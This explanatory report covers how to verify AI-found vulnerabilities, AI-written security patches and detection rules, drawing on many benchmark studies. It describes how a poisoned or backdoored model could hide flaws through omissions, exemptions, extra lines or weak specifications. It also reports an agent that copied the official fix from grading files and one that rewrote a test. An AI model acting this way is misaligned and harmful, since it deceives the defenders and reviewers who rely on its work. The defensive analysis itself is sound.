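A poisoned model could exploit this weakness by omitting one kind of flaw in one project and reporting everything else accurately. Every report it wrote could then pass all of Cloudflare's checks. A compromised Validator could also hide flaws by rejecting real findings. People can guard against that by re-examining a random sample of rejected findings, but this does not help with flaws that no Hunter reported.

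### Estimating what a search missed

One partial remedy is to have the model search code with known flaws and count how many it finds. Researchers can use past vulnerabilities, as Li's team did, or plant new ones. For *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues built five web applications with 118 known flaws and had leading models attack them without seeing the source code. The models found 4% to 8% of the flaws, or 10% to 19% with extra security tools. These figures warrant caution because the researchers were promoting their own specialized models, and one of the tested models, GPT-5.4, often refused to take part.

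Testing a model on known flaws measures its miss rate only for similar flaws. If it finds all 60 planted flaws, the 3/*n* rule puts that miss rate below 5%, at 95% confidence. Subtler flaws may be much harder to find, and the model may recognize a published vulnerability from its training data. Because a backdoor stays hidden without its trigger, an organization should plant the flaws in a private copy of its own code. Even then, the attacker may have chosen a type of flaw that the test leaves out.

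Another approach is to compare two finders, using a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the first model finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear on both lists. The second model has then found a share *m*/*n*₁ of the first model's flaws. If it finds the same share of all flaws, the total number is about

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

For example, if the models find 60 and 50 flaws and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain.

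This estimate is usually too low because it assumes that the models' successes are independent. If the code contained another 100 flaws that neither model could recognize, the two lists would not change and the estimate would still be 100. In Li's tests, Codex and Claude Code found many of the same vulnerabilities, so the method would probably underestimate how many they missed.

A record of where the model looked can also help. Cloudflare divides each repository into areas, lists the types of attack to try in each, and sends Hunters back to combinations of area and attack type that have had little attention. The search continues until these extra runs stop producing findings. The record shows which areas no Hunter examined, but a Hunter may have examined an area badly, and a lack of new findings may only mean that the current models can't find more.

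The most informative way to check for tampering is to compare the models' results across projects. The first model may have a backdoor if it misses a certain type of flaw in one project but catches it elsewhere, while a second model from an unrelated family keeps finding that type in the same project. The project could also be unusually difficult for the first model, so the pattern is a reason to investigate. Even if the two models agree in every project, both could be missing the flaw that an attacker wanted to hide.

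## How can an AI-written patch be verified?

A patch can stop the attack described in a report and still leave the flaw in place, so verifying one takes several checks. From weakest to strongest, these are confirming that the proof of concept no longer works, trying related attacks, testing that normal behavior is intact, having a reviewer confirm that the patch fixes the root cause, and proving mathematically that the code is correct. A proof is rarely practical for a whole program, but it can be for a small, critical part.

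### A patch in the wrong place

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes an AI agent's failed attempt to repair CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates Ruby code into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then carries out. If a program calls a function with 14 or fewer arguments (the values it passes to the function), the compiler leaves them in separate slots. If there are 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array (a list) and puts it in one slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments to decide which arrangement to expect.

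In one kind of assignment, two extra values also take up slots. The compiler should therefore start packing at 13 ordinary arguments (15 values in total), but it checked for 14. With 13 ordinary arguments, it left all 15 values unpacked. The virtual machine expected an array, so it treated the first value as the address of one and read memory it should not have accessed.

The sanitizer reported the crash in the virtual machine, where the illegal read happened. The mruby developers corrected the packing condition in the compiler. The AI agent did not change the compiler and instead added a check at the crash site that the first value was an array.

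The agent's patch stops the proof-of-concept crash, but it protects only one of the virtual machine's several routines that read arguments. The crash came from an assignment to part of a string, and a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an illegal read. If the first argument is itself an array, the new check passes, and the virtual machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole list of arguments. The program then keeps running with the wrong values.

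Unpatched mruby makes the same silent mistake, so comparing its output before and after the agent's patch would show no difference. Only a comparison with a correct fix would reveal the mistake.

| Check | Result for the agent's mruby patch | What could still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept no longer works | Pass | The same flaw may be reachable another way |
| Related attacks fail | Fail: an array assignment still causes an illegal read | Nobody may have tried the attack that works |
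| Normal behavior is correct | Fail, but only in comparison with a correct fix | The tests may not cover the affected behavior |
| Reviewer confirms the root cause | Fail: the compiler still has the wrong number | The reviewer may have misunderstood the code |
| Formal proof | Depends on the property someone tries to prove | The property may be the wrong one |

### Trying other attacks

Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. In a preliminary study, Shen and colleagues gave agents 300 known flaws in C and C++ programs. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the proof of concept in 97.3% of cases, but 81% of its patches changed a function listed in the crash report. For 92 of the flaws, the developers had made their repair outside the listed functions, yet 64% of Codex's patches for these flaws stopped the proof of concept by changing a listed function.

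A patch in the right place can also be incomplete, and people make this mistake too. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and a malicious archive could once make it write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that rejected any file whose path did not begin with that folder's path. The check compared only characters, so if the folder was called "target", files in a neighboring folder called "target_EVIL" also passed. The developers closed this gap in 2025, more than nine years later. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one.

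Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) use the plexus-utils case in *P2Patch* to argue that every patch should be tested against new attacks. In their system, one agent writes a patch and another looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw. Each exploit that works on the running program becomes a permanent test for later patches. They tested the system on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a new exploit after the patch had blocked the original one.

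The team measured the improvement using exploits that neither agent had seen. The final patches blocked 84.7% of the exploits that the official fix blocks, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt by Claude Code. They also blocked 62.5% of the exploits that still worked after the official fix, compared with 42.1% for the single attempt. So continued attacks make patches better, but a fair number of exploits still get through.

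An exploit may fail because the patch works, but it will also fail if the patched program doesn't build or the test times out. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore count build failures and timeouts as inconclusive. When the attacking agent finds nothing more, they conclude only that a limited search failed.

If the attacking agent runs on the same compromised model as the patching agent, it may miss the exploit that matters. Fuzzing can produce related attacks without a model. Shen's team started from the original proof of concept and spent ten minutes generating inputs that followed nearly the same path through the program, then fuzzed more broadly for another ten. The focused search typically found 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four for the broad search.

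### Testing normal behavior

An agent can also stop an attack by breaking a feature. One agent removed a memory overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

A patch can break working behavior without failing existing tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two possible repairs to PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The function used to crash if one endpoint was a number and the other was an empty list. PHP's developers corrected the condition that decides whether to treat the endpoints as text. A more defensive patch adds a check where the crash occurred and returns an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one also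 rejects a number paired with a numeral in quotation marks, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only a test that the developers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches.

Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs for which the developers had added new tests along with the fix. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the proof-of-concept attack for 90.2% of the bugs and passed the projects' existing tests for 94.6%, but they passed the developers' new tests for only 60.7%. Almost a third of the patches that stopped the attack failed the new tests. A few of these may have been reasonable repairs that differed from the developers' in some detail. The result still shows that an existing test suite is a weak check on a security patch, because nobody wrote it to test for the flaw being patched.

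PatchBench, the benchmark Shen's team published in September 2026, combines related attacks with tests of normal behavior. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. The researchers kept only flaws whose correct repair lies outside the functions in the crash report. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, because agents may remember public fixes from training. A remembered fix works for the user, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new flaw. In the preliminary study, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own, but on PatchBench almost none did.

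For the semantic validation, the researchers ran harmless inputs through each patched program. The program had to run without sanitizer errors, produce the same output as a version with a hand-checked correct fix, and pass the project's unit tests. The table shows six of the 11 agents. The Atlantis system won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in automated repair.

| Agent | Stops original proof of concept | Also stops related attacks | Also preserves normal behavior |
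|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

GPT-5's patches stopped the proof-of-concept attack far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash's, but Gemini solved slightly more of the tasks. Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original attack and 45.3% passed every check. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted Codex only from 59.2% to 61.5%. These rates probably understate how well agents fix ordinary flaws, because the task selection excluded every case in which the crash report points to the mistake. OpenAI, whose model came first, was among the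 funders.

A team fixing a newly discovered flaw has no correct version to compare its patch with. It can compare the patched program with the old one on inputs that do not trigger the flaw, which would catch the deleted nDPI feature but not the silent error in mruby. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark from Meta (2025), looks for new crashes and compares the internal state of functions. Shen and colleagues object that comparing internal state can reject good patches, because two programs can give the same output by different steps. Their own comparison of final outputs rejected 18 of Codex's patches that no other check rejected, and a manual review found that all 18 were wrong.

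### Confirming the root cause

To confirm a root cause, a reviewer has to trace the fault backwards from the crash. In mruby, that means finding out why the virtual machine expected an array that the compiler had never made. The cause is the wrong number in the compiler, so a patch that doesn't touch the compiler needs a very good explanation.

Automatic checks can't replace manual review, even when they are as thorough as PatchBench's. Shen and colleagues found by manual review that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every automatic check left the root cause partly unfixed. That lowers Codex's success rate from 59% to about 55%.

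Similar evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. They searched open-source projects containing 63 vulnerabilities, most of which the organizers had written for the competition. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of concept up to two, because a patch saves developers more work. The organizers tested each patch against every team's exploits. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems took an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch, and each successful task cost about $152.

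Shen and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis of patches that the winning team's system and Claude Code wrote for these vulnerabilities. Between 16% and 38% of the patches passed every automatic check but were wrong.

The winning team repeated the exercise with newer agents in early 2026 and reviewed all 630 patches by hand. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best agents correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code the year before. About 20% of the best setup's passing patches were wrong. Overall, the team found 145 wrong patches that had passed the automatic checks. The most common problem, in 55 of them, was that the patch changed normal behavior. Another 38 treated the symptom rather than the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak.

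Some of these judgments depend on knowing what the software is for. One flaw involved Log4j, a Java library that records events and can look up information on other computers as it does. Many agents restricted the kinds of lookup allowed, but the reviewers decided that the feature had to be switched off. The reviewers could not agree on whether four patches were correct.

Another model can help choose between patches. Team Atlanta had GPT-5.3 Codex pick the best of several agents' patches, all of which had passed the automatic tests. The chosen patches were at least as good overall as those of the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. But this method can't yield a correct patch if all the candidates are wrong.

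### The dispute over 1Password's study

The most pessimistic figures come from 1Password, which makes a password manager. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities that became public between March and May 2026, including one in Linux and one in Chrome. They deliberately chose flaws whose official fixes were complex. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080 patches.

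1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26.0% of the AI-written patches tested fixed the flaw without wrongly changing anything else. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but wrongly changed something else. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or did both. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. In the Spring AI library, for instance, user input could reach a component that runs it as code. The proper repair was to use a restricted component that cannot run arbitrary code, but both models tested often filtered out dangerous characters instead.

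According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Trail of Bits argued in a September critique that some of 1Password's prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the models used only their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) that blocked the supplied exploit. It acknowledged that blocking one exploit is not a full repair, so 86% greatly overstates the success rate.

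1Password replied in an October update that it had wanted to imitate developers' working conditions, including default settings, limited budgets and mistaken information about the cause. It accepted that these choices may have held the models back, and it has published all the patches. When the guidance was correct and carefully checked, 31% of the patches were clean, compared with 15% when it was wrong. Wrong guidance therefore explains only a small part of the failures. The ban on testing and the default settings may explain more.

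The grading is a bigger weakness, because the two models graded the patches, including their own. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), points to figures from later in the paper. The grades matched the researchers' judgment only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 patches contained a known mistake, and the graders flagged it in 24. The official fix used as the answer key contained the same mistake, which the Linux maintainers corrected soon afterwards. Errors like this make the share of clean patches look too high, while the misleading prompts make it look too low. The 26.0% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well these models patch, even for complex flaws.

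Both sides have something at stake. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the 1Password paper criticizes two patches from that program. Trail of Bits also built Buttercup, one of the repair systems in PatchBench. 1Password used the paper to introduce a new research team. In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) faults the paper for ignoring earlier work and reports that its authors all came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain also used to work.

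The two companies disagree less about the patches than their headlines suggest. As in PatchBench, most patches blocked the exploit the model had been given, but far fewer were complete repairs. Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them as well as reading them, and to keep experts in the software as final reviewers.

### Results with newer models

More recent models do better on the closest available test, but it differs too much from PatchBench to compare directly. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports results for 250 tasks covering 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The researchers inserted new flaws into real projects and told the agents only what the software does and who might attack it. The agents had to find the flaws as well as fix them. A patch passed if it blocked the researchers' attacks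 and preserved the program's existing functions.

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of repair attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%, with Meta's Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon between them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6% at about four cents per attempt, so a team can now afford to generate repairs routinely. The agents were weakest on flaws in logins and in deciding which requests to trust, where no agent reached 60%. On cryptography, GPT-6 Astra reached 79.5%.

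With four attempts per task, Opus 5.5 produced at least one passing patch for 79.2% of the tasks. A team benefits from the extra attempts only if it can tell which patch is right, and it will not have the benchmark's hidden tests.

### When a patch fixes the flaw and adds another

None of these studies included a compromised model, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explicitly excluded planted malicious code. The success rates therefore apply only to unintentional errors. A poisoned model can fix a flaw and also add something else, as AISLE's models did with their marker line.

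Testing a patch with related attacks does little to expose harmful code it adds, because those attacks target the old flaw. Tests of normal behavior might expose the added code, but only if a test input happens to trigger it. The main defense is to require a reason for every line the patch adds, changes or deletes. Deletions matter because removing a safeguard can be as harmful as adding bad code.

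To narrow down which changes need explaining, the team undoes one change at a time, rebuilds the program, and reruns all the attacks and tests. If the results stay the same without a line, that line is not needed to pass the tests, and somebody has to explain what it is for. AISLE's marker line would have stood out at once. A list of the changed lines that no test executed is also useful, because the tests provide no evidence about those lines.

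This procedure can make a line look unnecessary when it protects against a case that the tests don't cover. It can also miss a planted flaw inside a line that the repair needs, such as a length check that allows one byte too many. Undoing that line brings back the original flaw, so the line looks essential. Reviewers therefore have to check that such a line is correct as well as necessary.

Unexplained changes are weak evidence of tampering, because people make them constantly. When Shen's team examined developers' own security fixes, it often had to remove unrelated edits. Reviewers can still reject an unexplained change without deciding whether it was malicious, then ask for a smaller patch or write one themselves.

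Tests written by the suspect model deserve even less trust than its patch. If the model misunderstood the flaw, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and a poisoned model can leave out the test case that would expose its sabotage. Le and colleagues found that an agent rewrote an existing test while repairing Fiber, a web application framework. The repair was correct and the new test was sensible, but an agent that can edit tests can also weaken them.

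Le's team now restores the affected test files to their original versions before judging a patch. It also keeps the agent away from the files used for grading, because an agent in an earlier setup found the official fix there and copied it. A development team can do the same by running its own tests on a separate machine that the agent cannot write to. Tests written by the model can still help, but each one should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A test that passes on both is no evidence that the flaw is gone.

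Vendors' success rates need similar scrutiny. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) suggests asking whether the vendor ran the maintainers' tests, whether the agent could search the internet or the project's history for the answer, what the prompt included about building and testing the code, and how the vendor counted timeouts and other technical failures.

### What a formal proof guarantees

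A test covers one input, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone first writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the code must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code satisfies the specification, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step.

A machine-checked proof is especially valuable when the code's author may be compromised. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it makes no difference who wrote it. A poisoned model can fail to produce a proof, but it can't get an invalid one accepted unless the checker has a flaw. Trail of Bits considers language models unreliable for writing code without both human review and formal verification.

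The guarantee extends only to what the specification states. Take the plexus-utils flaw again. Let *d* be the path of the chosen folder and *p*(*e*) the path to which the program writes archive entry *e*. The 2016 fix amounts to this specification:

for every entry *e* that the program writes, *p*(*e*) begins with *d*.

The developers could have proved that their code satisfied it. The proof would have been valid, and an attacker could still have written files to the neighboring "target_EVIL" folder, because that path does begin with the same characters. The 2025 fix corresponds to a better specification:

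for every entry *e* that the program writes, *p*(*e*) = *d*, or *p*(*e*) begins with *d* followed by a path separator.

Both paths must be in their full, standard form, with any shortcuts resolved. The two specifications differ by one character in the path, and no proof checker could have determined which specification the developers needed.

A specification can also be correct but too narrow. If the agent had added its check to every mruby routine that reads arguments, the patched program might provably never read memory illegally, yet still compute with the wrong values. Ruling this out would require specifying what Ruby programs are supposed to do, which is a much larger task. Similarly, a proof that a function returns the right answer does not rule out an extra line that writes to a log or opens a network connection. To exclude such lines, the specification has to list everything the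 function is allowed to affect.

For a patch, there is sometimes a convenient shortcut. Let *D* be the set of inputs that trigger the flaw, and write *P* for the old program and *P*′ for the patched one. The specification is then

*P*′(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every *x* outside *D*, and *P*′ safely rejects every *x* in *D*.

If the comparison covers everything the program does, not just its final answer, it rules out any addition that changes behavior on ordinary inputs. This works well if the old program handled everything except the dangerous inputs correctly. It would be wrong for mruby, whose old version also mishandled inputs that did not crash it. The approach also depends on somebody defining *D* correctly.

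An attacker who controls the model has more to gain from corrupting the specification than the proof. If the model writes both, it can choose a property that sounds reassuring and that the code satisfies, but that doesn't rule out the planted flaw. A person who understands the software should write the specification, or at least read it as carefully as the code. The specification is often shorter than the code, so this is realistic for a path check or a function that reads a message format.

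Proving a whole system correct takes much more work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, whose original proof took roughly 11 person-years. Models can now write much of a proof, which reduces the labor but doesn't help decide what the software should do. A proof about source code also applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code faithfully. Thompson's altered compiler would have added its backdoor even to a verified login program.

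## How can an AI-written detection rule be verified?

The main evidence that a detection rule works comes from running it on recorded data, so that evidence can only be as good as the recordings. A formal proof is little help, because nobody can write an exact specification that separates attacks from ordinary activity.

### What the rules match

Detection rules are commonly written in three formats. Suricata rules match network traffic. YARA rules match files. Each YARA rule lists pieces of text or bytes, plus a condition stating which must be present. Sigma rules match log entries, such as a record that a user started a program. Sigma isn't specific to one product, so security teams convert the rules into the query language of their own log system.

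This short Suricata rule looks for requests for phpinfo, a page that shows how a web server is configured:

```
alert http any any -> $HOME_NET any (msg:"phpinfo page requested"; http.uri; content:"/phpinfo."; sid:1000001;)
```

The part before the brackets makes Suricata raise an alert about web traffic going to the organization's network. The part inside the brackets gives the alert's wording, the text to look for in the requested address, and an identification number.

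The rule is valid but poor. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, describe a very similar one that raised alerts even when the server did not reveal the page. It also missed requests in which the attacker had encoded the address, and pages with a different name. Its F1 score was 0.56. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of alerts that are right, with recall *R*, the share of attacks that the rule catches:

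F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

A better rule, which looked for the page's title in the server's reply, scored a perfect 1.0.

### False alarms and silence

The phpinfo rule was both too noisy and too quiet. False alarms do more damage than their rate suggests, because attacks are so rare.

Suppose a network produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A rule that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else raises 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. That makes 10,090 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general, if a share π of events is malicious, the rule catches a share *r* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

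*P* = *r*π/(*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Catching every attack would add only ten real alerts a day, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would remove about 9,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the rule could wrongly flag only about nine harmless events in a million.

Missed detections are hard to notice. In one test in *MARS* (2026), a set of rules gave points to Linux programs for suspicious features. None of the 298 malicious programs scored enough to raise an alert, but 40 harmless ones did. The set contained no rule written specifically for Linux programs. An analyst using it would have seen alerts and might have assumed that the rules were working.

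### How well language models write rules

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025), published by the email security company Sublime Security, is one of the first careful comparisons of AI-written and human-written detection rules. The researchers hid one human-written rule at a time from Sublime's AI agent, ADÉ, gave ADÉ a malicious email that the hidden rule would have caught, and had it write its own rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that Sublime had received for analysis over 14 days. The table gives three of the 11 published comparisons and the totals.

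| Rule | Human: malicious emails caught | Human: false alarms | ADÉ: malicious emails caught | ADÉ: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Fake voicemail notification | 304 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Imitation of the company Coinbase | 33 | 2 | 116 | 16 |
| All 11 rules | 3,345 | 66 | 740 | 16 |

About 98% of alerts were correct for both ADÉ's rules and the human-written ones, but ADÉ's rules caught only 22% as many malicious emails. These totals may count an email twice if two rules flagged it. Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge that ADÉ was at a disadvantage because it saw a single email, while the human authors had worked from a large collection. For both sets of rules, false alarms may make up a larger share of alerts in an ordinary inbox, which probably contains a much lower proportion of attacks than the emails sent in for analysis.

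Sublime's own score does not reflect the difference in coverage, because it ignores missed attacks. It averages the share of a rule's alerts that were correct with the share that were both correct and found by no other rule. ADÉ's voicemail rule could therefore score higher than the human-written one (0.917 against 0.826), although it caught six malicious emails and the human-written rule caught 304. In the study, a reviewer had to approve each of ADÉ's rules. Sublime has since released the agent to its enterprise customers "with full autonomy", according to Williams, La and Perennial in *ADÉ is now generally available*.

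A larger test from September 2026 found the opposite problem in one coding agent. In *RuleAutoPilot*, Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026) had models write Suricata rules from 1,296 recordings of malware network traffic. They compared the results with those of Emerging Threats Open, a free set of rules that specialists maintain. On a subset of 200 recordings, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code wrote rules that caught 97% of the connections the specialists' rules flagged, but flagged 11 times as many connections overall. In the researchers' own system, which tests every rule before accepting it, the same model's rules caught 83% and flagged about 1.5 times as many. The researchers' system had a slightly better F1 score, at 0.656 compared with 0.623 for Claude Code.

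Those scores are based on how well a rule matches the human-written ones, so a rule that recognizes the malware by another valid sign counts as wrong. Human rules are also far from perfect. Teuwen and colleagues had 60 people, mostly students, write rules for a warm-up exercise and three simulated attacks, then tested the rules on attack variants the participants had not seen. Average recall was 0.59, and three working experts reached only 0.65. An AI-written rule that misses a third of an attack's variants may therefore be no worse than the rules a security team already uses.

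*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is less useful as a measure of detection, because 35% of the marks are for steps such as finding the right threat report. In addition, GPT-5 Mini judged the quality of the Sigma rules, and many of the models tested were its close relatives. The best score was 0.637 out of 1, for Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores fell from 0.585 on Linux tasks to 0.282 on attacks in cloud systems, where the agent has to connect several kinds of log.

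*Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) asked ten practitioners to judge rules for Snort, whose format closely resembles Suricata's. They considered the rules correct and usable only 37.5% of the time. The four most experienced practitioners rejected 11 of the 16 they judged. All the models were older open-weight ones, so current models would probably do better, but nobody has repeated the study with them.

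### Syntax and replay

Rehman and colleagues measured what each of their checks contributed, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. When a rule failed a check, their system tried to repair it up to three times and dropped it if it still failed.

| Checks applied | F1 | Rules that fired on their own malware recording | Harmless recordings that set off an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 72.1% | 0.091% |
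| Syntax | 0.456 | 71.5% | 0.091% |
| Syntax and attack replay | 0.537 | 80.9% | 0.128% |
| Syntax, attack replay and ordinary traffic | 0.539 | 81.1% | 0.006% |

The syntax check loads the rule into Suricata to see whether it is valid. This is necessary, but it proves very little about whether the rule detects the intended attack. In Di Filippo's study, up to 90% of the larger models' rules had valid syntax, but one valid rule labeled as detecting attacks on remote logins actually matched file-sharing traffic. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) tested models on 188 Sigma tasks and found that several wrote valid rules whose detection logic differed considerably.

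Replaying a recorded attack improved the rules most. A rule can still fire for the wrong reason, because a recording of malware also contains harmless connections, such as the computer checking for updates, so someone should confirm which connection set off the alert. Even after all three checks, the valid rules for 95 of the 1,296 recordings missed every relevant connection, and another 211 recordings had no valid rule.

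The replay against ordinary traffic hardly changed F1 but removed about 95% of the remaining false alarms. A model's judgment of what is suspicious can't replace this check. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro called a harmless program malicious, partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the researchers turned that judgment into a rule, it flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless programs.

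Saul's team had Gemini write 13,998 rules from reports of how malware behaved. They kept the 8,648 that passed several checks, including raising no false alarms on 7,006 harmless programs. Over the following 12 months of data, the remaining rules together caught 94.2% of malware but wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless programs. Passing the false alarm check shows only that a single rule's false alarm rate is probably below about 0.04%, and these small rates add up across thousands of rules. Software also changes over time. A team therefore needs to regularly test the whole set of rules together on recent data from its own network.

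### Variants of the attack

A rule that fits one recording of an attack too closely will miss the next version. Participants in Teuwen's workshop could see the results of a few tests while they worked. Once their rules passed those tests, further changes didn't consistently improve results on the hidden tests, and about half of the participants didn't try to improve their rules further. This suggests that someone other than the rule's author should choose the attack variants used for testing and hide them from the author, whether the author is a person or a model.

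In Rehman's study, AI-written rules did fairly well on other samples from the same malware family, with an F1 of 0.67 compared with 0.75 for the human-written rules. But Rehman and colleagues did not consider an attacker who studies the system and adapts the malware to evade its rules.

### Gradual release and the CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. The company's engineers, not AI, had prepared the update's matching criteria, which do the same job as detection rules. The update had passed an automated validator.

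According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the validator used a definition that listed 21 input fields for this type of rule, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there. When the software tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have and crashed Windows.

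The company had stress-tested this type of rule in March, and according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the next rules of the type worked as expected. This gave the company some reason for confidence but no evidence about the 21st field, because every earlier test and release had accepted any value there. The validator could not detect the mismatch because it compared the rule with an incorrect description of the software. Loading the new rule into the real software and giving it a matching event would have exposed the fault.

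CrowdStrike now tests every new set of criteria and releases it to progressively larger groups, with a waiting period between stages. It also lets customers decide when to accept updates. Gradual release is a good safeguard against crashes and floods of alerts, which show up quickly. It is much weaker against rules that miss attacks, because a missed attack causes no visible problem in any of the groups.

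### Rules that leave something out

A missed detection is also the failure an attacker would most want from a tampered model. A rule that raises false alarms attracts attention, but one that exempts a single case, such as one user account, passes every test that lacks that case. Its syntax is valid, it fires on the recorded attack, and it may raise slightly fewer alerts on ordinary traffic than an untampered rule. Adding more random tests is unlikely to help, because they will rarely include the exempted case, just as they rarely include an unknown trigger.

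Engineers often add exemptions to reduce false alarms, and the replay against ordinary traffic rewards a model for doing the same, so an exemption is not suspicious in itself. A model can also leave out a rule. If a threat report describes five steps of an attack and the model writes good rules for four of them, all four pass their tests, but the missing rule can't be tested, just as a finding left out of a vulnerability report can't be.

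No public study seems to have tested whether a poisoned model would write rules like this. Rehman and colleagues assume that rule generation takes place in a trusted environment. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns threat reports into Sigma rules, but it assumes that nobody has manipulated the reports. The experiments on poisoned code-writing models make the attack plausible, since a rule is much like a short program, but they cannot show how often it would work.

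Rules are short enough to read in full. A reviewer can list the steps in the threat report, check that each one has a rule, and ask for a reason for every exemption. A quick way to test that reason is to remove the exemption and replay recorded ordinary traffic. If false alarms do not increase, the exemption may serve no purpose. It could also cover a rare case missing from the recording, so the result justifies asking about the exemption but does not show that it is malicious.

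A rule can also be too narrow without containing an explicit exemption, because it requires a detail that only some versions of the attack have. ADÉ's rules were narrow in this way, with no sign of tampering. The best check is to have a person, or a model from an unrelated family, write a second rule for the same attack, then to run both rules on the same data and examine the events that only one flags. For the reply-address fraud in Sublime's test, this comparison would have found more than 1,500 malicious emails that ADÉ's rule missed.

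## What should human reviewers do, and what process do published guides recommend?

Human reviewers should focus on what tools cannot determine, such as what the software is supposed to do and why each line of a patch is there. The usual advice that a person should review everything is hard to follow when AI writes patches faster than people can read them. People also miss flaws in code they have read.

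### Programmers using an AI assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people at Stanford and elsewhere five short programming tasks with security pitfalls. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of answers that were secure, including some that did not work properly.

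| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Convert a number to text in C | 21% | 14% |

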